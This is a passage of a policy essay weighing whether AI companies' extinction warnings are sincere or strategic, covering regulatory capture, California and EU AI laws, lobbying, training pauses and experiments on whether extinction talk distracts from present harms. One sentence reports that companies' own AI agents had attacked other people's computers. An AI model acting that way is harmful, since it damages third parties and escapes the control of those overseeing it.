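AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a harsher comparison, with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful, and their answer, that more research was needed, became a corporate slogan. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have found a better method. Instead of disputing present harms,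 they point to a far greater future one, which makes the present harms look small and the executives look indispensable. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

His evidence is mostly about timing. Before 2023, European officials who spoke of AI risks meant proven ones. In a speech that September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised America's voluntary rules. She went on to push for a weaker AI Act. But the Act that EU legislators adopted in 2024 kept its rules on present harms, such as biased hiring software, and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission proposed delaying and trimming parts of it in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, citing competitiveness and the burden on business. Talk of extinction may have done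 at least as much to add rules to the Act as to remove them.

In the autumn of 2026 the companies had more to gain than in 2023. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), pointed to the coming midterm elections and to the money that both companies and their investors stood to make from stock-market listings. When the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned that September and called for a pause, both companies used the occasion to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the companies were more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance or AI in war. Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had just paused training its most advanced models.

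### Beliefs older than the business

The tobacco comparison suggests checking what companies say in public against their internal papers. Cigarette companies' papers eventually showed that their own scientists accepted what the executives publicly denied. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some comparable papers public, and they mostly support the view that the warnings are sincere. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. His private view matched what he had published on his blog that February. The email also shows how easily fear and ambition go together, because Altman gave the danger as a reason to start a laboratory.

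Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company three years later. Such statements predate most of the money in AI, but a serious interest in existential risk could already help a founder meet investors in 2010. DeepMind's first investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both moved in circles that discussed superintelligence. Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

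Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have written the best-known critical history of those circles. Their 2024 paper groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of these movements hope to improve human beings through technology, expect an explosion of machine intelligence, or give great weight to people who may live in the far future. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

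According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of the movement's leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They found overlapping membership, a preoccupation with IQ, billionaire donors, and a belief in both paradise and apocalypse. In their view, utopia and doom are "two sides of the same coin", because both make AGI the most important thing anyone could work on. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can then call itself a guardian of humanity while it sells unsafe products. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, says the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

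This account fits poorly with the purely strategic explanation, because people who believe an ideology aren't inventing it to sell software, even if it helps them do so. Gebru and Torres therefore come closest to the mixed explanation. But their category is too broad to explain who warns and who doesn't. It includes both Andreessen, who scorns talk of extinction, and effective altruists who spend their money trying to prevent it. An idea's ancestry also can't refute it. Francis Galton founded eugenics, but he also helped found modern statistics, and statisticians still use his methods. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on where the founders' ideas came from.

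### Capture and fixed costs

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated companies rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual outcome, because an industry cares far more about its own rules than any voter does. Captured rules can be weak, or they can be strict ones that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot.

Strict rules can favour large companies when compliance costs the same whatever a company's size. A hypothetical law might require every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, security and lawyers. That would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company might gladly pay, and even campaign for the law, if it removed a hundred such start-ups from the market. If the cost were instead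 0.2 per cent of revenue, the start-up would owe $40,000 and the large company would gain no advantage.

Legislators know this problem, and their frontier AI laws mostly exempt small companies. SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Its heaviest duties, including the published safety plan, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up in the example would have no obligations under the law. The EU similarly presumes that its rules on the largest risks apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

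Exempting companies below a revenue line would shift the disadvantage to medium-sized challengers just above it. If the hypothetical $20 million cost began at SB 53's revenue line, a company just above the line would pay 4 per cent of its revenue, 20 times the share that the $10 billion company pays. But SB 53 mainly requires paperwork, so its real cost is probably far below $20 million, and any such challenger already spends much more on chips. The capture argument therefore fails to show that SB 53 keeps competitors out.

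It explains weak rules better. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Companies can also benefit from rules on other subjects. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) claims that dominant firms use extinction talk to gain immunity from antitrust and privacy law. No such immunity exists. When talk of extinction was at its height, US government lawyers proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. However, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 for a smaller exemption, which would let AI laboratories share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Amodei wants waivers that would go further and let companies agree on the pace of development. Rivals allowed to agree to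 slow down would need close supervision to stop them from also colluding for their own gain.

### What the companies' acts cost them

An act is evidence of a company's motive only if a company with a different motive would have been less likely to do it. Large sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity because cynical companies are less willing to make them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If nine in ten sincere companies would endorse a mild law, and six in ten cynical ones would too, an endorsement raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 60 per cent. If half of sincere companies would give up a year's lead over their rivals, but only one in ten cynical ones would, giving up that lead raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to 83 per cent.

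Three proposed laws gave developers a chance to act on their warnings. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe.

| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2025 code of practice | Lobbied in 2022 for lighter duties on general-purpose models; signed the code | Signed the code | Refused to sign the code |
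| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |

OpenAI's record fits poorly with a plan to shut out competitors through strict rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but he also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he withdrew within days. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules were a matter for the federal government. A cynic can still explain this as a strategy of delay, since the strict rules OpenAI requested were always for future systems, not the ones it was selling.

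Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals, but has given up little by doing so. It already published the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires, and said the law would formalise what it and others were doing. It supported SB 1047 only after legislators had accepted many of its requests to soften the bill. Musk also backed SB 1047, which would have covered his own company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it exempted smaller models that might be just as dangerous, although that exemption counts against the charge of regulatory capture.

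The developers differ more sharply in their campaign spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

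The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. The industry had learned how unpopular it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent where it could make a difference backed losing candidates.

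Anthropic's spending is weak evidence of its motive, because a sincere company and one that hoped to gain from regulation would both have supported Bores. The spending against him is stronger evidence. If the industry as a whole were using fear of extinction to obtain favourable safety laws, its richest political network would hardly have spent millions to defeat a man who wrote such a law. In November Brockman co-signed OpenAI's statement on keeping people in control, although he had helped to pay for a campaign against binding state rules over the previous year. His donations, which cost him far more than the statement did, may still reflect a sincere view that only national rules can work.

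### Pauses, delays and fourteen days

The companies gave up more in the pauses of 2026 than in any earlier endorsement, and the pauses went beyond the white papers and workshops that Calo expected. OpenAI stopped some training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Neither has published the financial cost. They probably lost mainly time, since a company that is short of chips can use them to serve customers while training stops. The pauses also had benefits for the companies. OpenAI paused after incidents that had embarrassed it and could have led to lawsuits, and Anthropic used part of its delay to guard its model against theft, which any company would want to do anyway. OpenAI has told reporters that it discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google. A joint pause would hurt each of them much less, because none would fall behind the others.

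The least demanding of these acts is Anthropic's promised 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström believes that superintelligence may well kill everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates how much time the promise would gain. He assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that nothing advances during each wait. The total gain is then 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a man driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who proposes to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

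Amodei called the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment, and proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. On Häggström's assumptions, that would mean a delay of 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't accept the longer wait unless its competitors do. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Whether a delay by one company would help depends on what its competitors do in the meantime, which he doesn't settle. But his criticism shows that the 14-day promise is weak evidence of motive, since a company that believed none of its own warnings could easily wait two weeks.

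Kayser-Bril and Häggström both think the companies are protecting their business, but Kayser-Bril thinks they do this by exaggerating the danger, while Häggström thinks the danger is real and they do too little about it.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the claim that extinction warnings are strategic by compiling what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that if the idea served the industry, they should be spreading it, but most played it down or avoided it. He found only Musk saying outright that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Huang said that AI was no different from how microwaves work. When asked about extinction, Tim Cook of Apple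 called for regulation and avoided the question. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, granting that humanity might lose control of the technology.

Meta followed the same pattern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) records that Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative, "somewhat futuristic predictions" about AI. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg first met Musk in 2014 and tried to talk him out of his public warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, and he evidently expected the warnings to bring regulation he didn't want.

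Lovely added that Altman and Amodei had sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, and that an employee at a leading laboratory had told him the founders' concern was usually genuine. He concluded that the idea of a conspiracy by the large technology companies was wrong. The compilation supports that conclusion well, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except AI and may gain from claims that would only frighten Apple's customers. The large companies also had reason to leave the warnings to others, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

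Later events have complicated Lovely's picture. In 2024, the fear seemed to recede as large sums of money came within reach. Altman and Amodei returned to it in 2026, just as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, which is what the strategic explanation predicts. But their companies' own agents had also attacked other people's computers by then, so the renewed warnings could equally reflect sincere belief. Because the attacks and the preparations to sell shares came within months of each other, the timing of the warnings can't show which explanation is right.

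Scientists without a company to promote have given the same warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio issued similar warnings from a university in Montreal. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that year, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 per cent. Academics have interests too, such as reputation and grants, and some of the grants come from donors in the circles that Gebru and Torres describe. But Hinton gave up a well-paid post to give his warnings, and the claim that the companies invented the fear cannot explain why he did so. The companies may still profit from a fear that others share.

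The mixed explanation fits this record best. The beliefs are old and appear in private as well as in public. But most of the remedies the companies have accepted either required little sacrifice or came after an accident, though the pauses are a partial exception.

### Who should draft the rules

The companies' motives matter when someone has to write the rules, though they don't show how large the danger is. A drug company tests its own medicine and hands over the data, but a regulator decides whether the medicine goes on sale. A judge who owns shares in a company recuses herself from its cases, even if nobody doubts her honesty. Such rules don't depend on knowing anyone's motives, which is useful here because the public has little way to tell whether an executive is frightened or calculating.

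For AI, this would mean taking the companies' evidence seriously but giving less weight to the legal wording they propose on points where they stand to gain. These points include the revenue at which duties begin, the size of the fines, who chooses and pays the evaluators, what competitors may agree among themselves, and whether a federal law overrides stricter state ones. A company deserves more trust when it argues against its own interest on these points, as Anthropic did when it asked that states remain free to pass stricter laws. Huang and Andreessen deserve the same scrutiny when they argue for lighter rules, because they profit from faster development.

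Legislators can apply such scrutiny only if they have advisers who understand the technology and don't depend on the companies. The United States has a small body of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates some of the companies' models, though the companies submit them voluntarily.

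## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms AI does now. For example, a legislative committee that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend that hour on hiring software that rejects women, or on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The hypothesis could be true even if every executive who warns of extinction is sincere, because a sincere warning takes up as much of the committee's time as an insincere one.

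The worry that talk of extinction crowds out present harms predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that AI research had a blind spot, and feared that misplaced alarm would misdirect effort. In May 2023, after Hinton's warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. The best-known version is a *Nature* editorial from that June, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race and investors to spend, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

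### The argument in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues broke the argument into premises and checked each one. One of the six, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning.

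The argument begins with the premise that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the debate on AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

A further premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI does now, which leads to the conclusion that talk of extinction is a distraction. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

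Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and pictures, rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 probably explains both the increase in funding and the fear of extinction. Some of the new money could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in the debate too, but they dominated earlier debates about tobacco and energy without talking about extinction, usually by playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues add that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation may draw attention away from present harms, but regard this as ordinary commercial behaviour.

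Their case is weakest on how companies frame the debate. They find limited evidence that companies steer it towards the future, and point out that Sundar Pichai called biased pictures from Google's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. His response shows that a company will repair a present harm that embarrasses it, but it doesn't show what the company asks of legislators. In May 2023, OpenAI asked for strict rules on superintelligence but not on existing systems, which is the framing that the critics describe.

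Political leaders mostly did not focus on extinction at the expense of present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This ended both its measures against bias and its safety tests for the strongest models, so in this case the threat to action on present harms came from deregulation.

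Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the four effects, even if real, would amount to a distraction, because attention is not always zero-sum. Worry about extinction might draw attention from tax policy rather than from AI bias, or bring new people to the subject of AI who then notice the bias. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing racist text from training data may reduce bias but do nothing to restrain a superintelligence. Overall, they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

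That is a fair description of the evidence they had, but it does not refute the distraction argument. Their reconstruction leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen, which is that people can only think about so much, so a vivid danger displaces a dull one. This could happen without any rise in investment or any involvement by executives.

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares commercial flying, which has about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is 500,000 times higher.

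Price's rule is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not determine how much of a fixed budget the danger should get, and he accepts that somebody has to choose. That choice depends on how likely extinction is. Spending on it will seem a distraction to a critic who puts the chance at nil and overdue to someone who puts it at 5 per cent. Evidence that attention had shifted to extinction would therefore not show that the shift was a mistake. Whether attention has shifted at all is a factual question, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it.

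### What headlines did to 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with no repeat participants. They balanced each sample by sex and political ideology, and registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

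Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone or slant.

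Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of several existential risks, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the difference in ratings, in points, between people who read the existential headlines and people who read nothing. The number in brackets is the adjusted P value, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

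| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
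| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In Study 1, the rise in AI's perceived capability of causing present harms was statistically significant. Reading that AI might end the world apparently made people think somewhat worse of AI in general.

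The exception is in Study 2, where readers of the existential headlines rated how much present harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower. This drop missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. But it is larger than the 0.31 points by which the same kind of headline raised AI's perceived capability of causing catastrophe, on a ten-point scale, in Study 3. Anyone who counts that rise as an effect of the headlines has reason to hesitate before dismissing the drop.

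The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was the better test because it had more participants and each rated every statement in a category, rather than only one as in Study 2. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they allow for a small distraction effect but not one as large as Study 2's. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were. British readers may have reacted differently, but the article gives only a combined figure for the two countries. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

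The ratings also show that participants in Study 3 already thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although existential harm could include the end of humanity. Perhaps they pictured something milder, or rated anything bad at the top of the scale. Either way, the impact scale is poorly suited to detecting a small change in priorities.

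### What a survey of individuals leaves out

Distraction means failing to think about something, but a survey that asks about biased algorithms makes people think about them. Participants could also rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. Such ratings measure how worried people say they are when asked, not salience, which is how high they rank an issue among all issues.

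The control group had lived through a year of headlines about extinction before the experiments began, so the comparison measures only the effect of seeing five more. The few people who divide up money and legislative time also hear about AI from lobbyists and advisers for months. A committee chair could rate bias as a grave problem and never schedule a hearing on it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policy, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings. Finding out what institutions did requires looking at speeches, laws and budgets.

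### A speech and a law in Europe

In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament to illustrate AI's "very real threats". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech as a sign that fear of catastrophic AI was turning into policy decisions. It was the only warning about AI that she quoted, and she did not mention biased algorithms. But von der Leyen (2023) then used the warning to argue for adopting the AI Act "as soon as possible", and the Commission had drafted that law mainly to address present harms.

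She also proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments. Its members would be "scientists, tech companies and independent experts". The plan included no seats for people denied a job or a loan by an algorithm. The *Nature* editors' complaint that a narrow group dominates the debate fits this part of the speech well. Their complaint is about who gets heard, so it could be justified even if every topic got its fair share of time.

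At first glance, the AI Act's later history looks more like a case of extinction talk distracting from present harms. In June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the Act's duties, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council of member states approved the delay later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, a year late. The chapter on general-purpose models, which includes the duties on the largest risks, has applied since August 2025. Many of the protections against present harms are therefore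 delayed, while the rules closest to the extinction debate are already in force.

The reasons people give for the delay, however, have nothing to do with extinction. The same briefing reports that Europe's standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies need to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) blames company lobbying, helped by the Trump administration and the European far right. The two campaign groups compared eight proposed changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, with the industry's requests. Seven matched closely, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). These matches don't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the Commission had its own reasons to want lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and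 a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, notes the official talk of simplification and competitiveness and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The timing also counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, since the Commission proposed the delay more than two years after the extinction statement. The amendment added protections against present harms by banning tools that create fake nudes or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Concern about Europe's economy explains the delay much better than fear of extinction does. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, describes the whole package as a product of debate over innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

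The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit its government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to a climate summit, which discusses global warming and leaves air pollution to others. That defence works only if others address the remaining problems. The organisers said existing international talks and each country's own procedures would, but Britain had no AI law of its own at the time.

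*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions. Fifty-five per cent of the panel named the concentration of power in the largest US AI companies as an important gap in the EU's approach, more than named any other gap. The lack of ways for citizens to take part came next, at 45 per cent, tied with two other gaps. Critics say talk of extinction pushes these subjects aside, although the panel's answers do not show how the gaps arose.

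### Grants, searches and headlines

The best-known groups working on AI's present harms did not find it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023, which is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction took money from such work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year). In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though without a timetable.

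These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. A slower or relative loss is still possible, because foundations plan grants months ahead and nobody knows what the groups would have received if the extinction statement had never appeared. But some donors who pay for research on extinction might never have funded work on bias anyway.

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Google searches. Interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics was higher after the spring of 2023 than before. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), searches about AI and copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 standard deviations higher. Most topics showed no clear relationship. The estimates control for general interest in AI but not for a lawsuit or a new film that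 changed what people looked up, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes. But a count of alarming headlines can mislead when coverage as a whole is growing. If a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them on present harms, and 400 the next, 120 of them on present harms, the share on present harms falls from 60 to 30 per cent even though the number doubles, so critics and defenders could both cite accurate figures.

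### Narratives and the academic literature

Talk of extinction might also subtly change which policies seem possible. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts from three camps: Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, DAIR's research philosophy, and a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments intervene. They argue that each camp treats the path of AI as largely fixed and so narrows the choice of policies. People who fear extinction favour central control guided by experts, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile.

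Three texts can show how three groups argue, but not how legislators responded. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the critics of present harms helped to inform the EU's AI Act, so extinction talk can hardly have silenced them during the making of that law. The sense that AI is inevitable also doesn't depend on fear of extinction. By 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach had found it in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, which presented AI as a force that each country had to lead or fall behind.

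Bareis later worked with Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil to examine academic writing on extinction itself. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers linking AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading those papers in full. At least two of the three read each paper.

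Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics on which AI depends. Only one dealt explicitly with the power and strategic interests of large technology companies. Its author, Leggett, compared runaway AI to the corporate economy, which he described as a machine that already manipulates people for a return on capital. Many of the other papers offered probabilities or dates for catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers create an impression of precision and turn their authors into "experts" on the future. That could affect whom governments invite to advise them, and a government that takes advice only from this literature will learn little about who owns the technology.

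The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed work on extinction neglects company power. It can't show that this work drew attention away from company power, because Bareis and colleagues searched for papers about catastrophe. Their search would have missed a paper on Google's monopoly unless the paper also mentioned extinction or something like it. They observe that critical work seems to appear outside the two databases they used. They also leave out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place, and often write "many" or "some" papers without giving a count.

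They nonetheless assert that resources spent on one possible future are "inevitably" taken from another future or from a present problem. Swoboda and colleagues reject this zero-sum premise, and the review doesn't test it. Its political examples are also uneven. It credits Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance with helping to move the extinction agenda into US policymaking, although Andreessen ridicules that agenda.

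### A test for institutions

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what legislatures, regulators and foundations would have done about present harms if nobody had talked about extinction. They can't observe that, but they could compare institutions that took up extinction risk with similar ones that did not. They might sort every AI hearing, enforcement case and grant since 2021 by the harm it concerned, and record the hours, staff and money that went into it.

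The distraction hypothesis would be right about foundations if those that began to fund work on extinction then gave less to work on bias and fraud than comparable foundations did, and wrong if they gave as much or more. The same comparison would be especially informative for parliamentary committees, because their number of sitting days is fixed, while a foundation can increase its budget. Researchers can run the test twice because the warnings were renewed in autumn 2026. If time spent on present harms fell after both the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the excitement over ChatGPT's launch could not explain both declines, since only the first wave of warnings came soon after the launch.

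## Whether the warnings bring the public in

A warning that AI could kill everyone gives the public more influence over AI only if it leads people to act and their action changes what a company or government decides. People first have to believe the warning and worry about it, and worry doesn't follow automatically from belief. The worry then has to stand out among the other issues they care about, and enough of them have to vote, march, give money or go to court because of it.

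Some people drop out at each step between hearing a warning and acting on it. Suppose half the people at each step went on to the next. Of 1,000 people who heard a warning, 500 would believe it, 250 would worry, 125 would rank the issue high and about 60 would act. Most people could therefore call AI dangerous in a poll while very few of them did anything about it. Politicians can also respond to a warning before the public has played any part.

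Warnings can change beliefs, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, and longer exposure may change them more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment at 70 per cent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

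If newcomers elsewhere respond the same way, a warning that reaches many people for the first time could change many minds. But these newcomers had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and a survey taken just afterwards can't show whether the change lasted or led anyone to act.

### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to measure a later step, people's willingness to act, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

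Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore saw each message a little over three times on average, alongside varying sets of other messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might all rate highly if shown one at a time.

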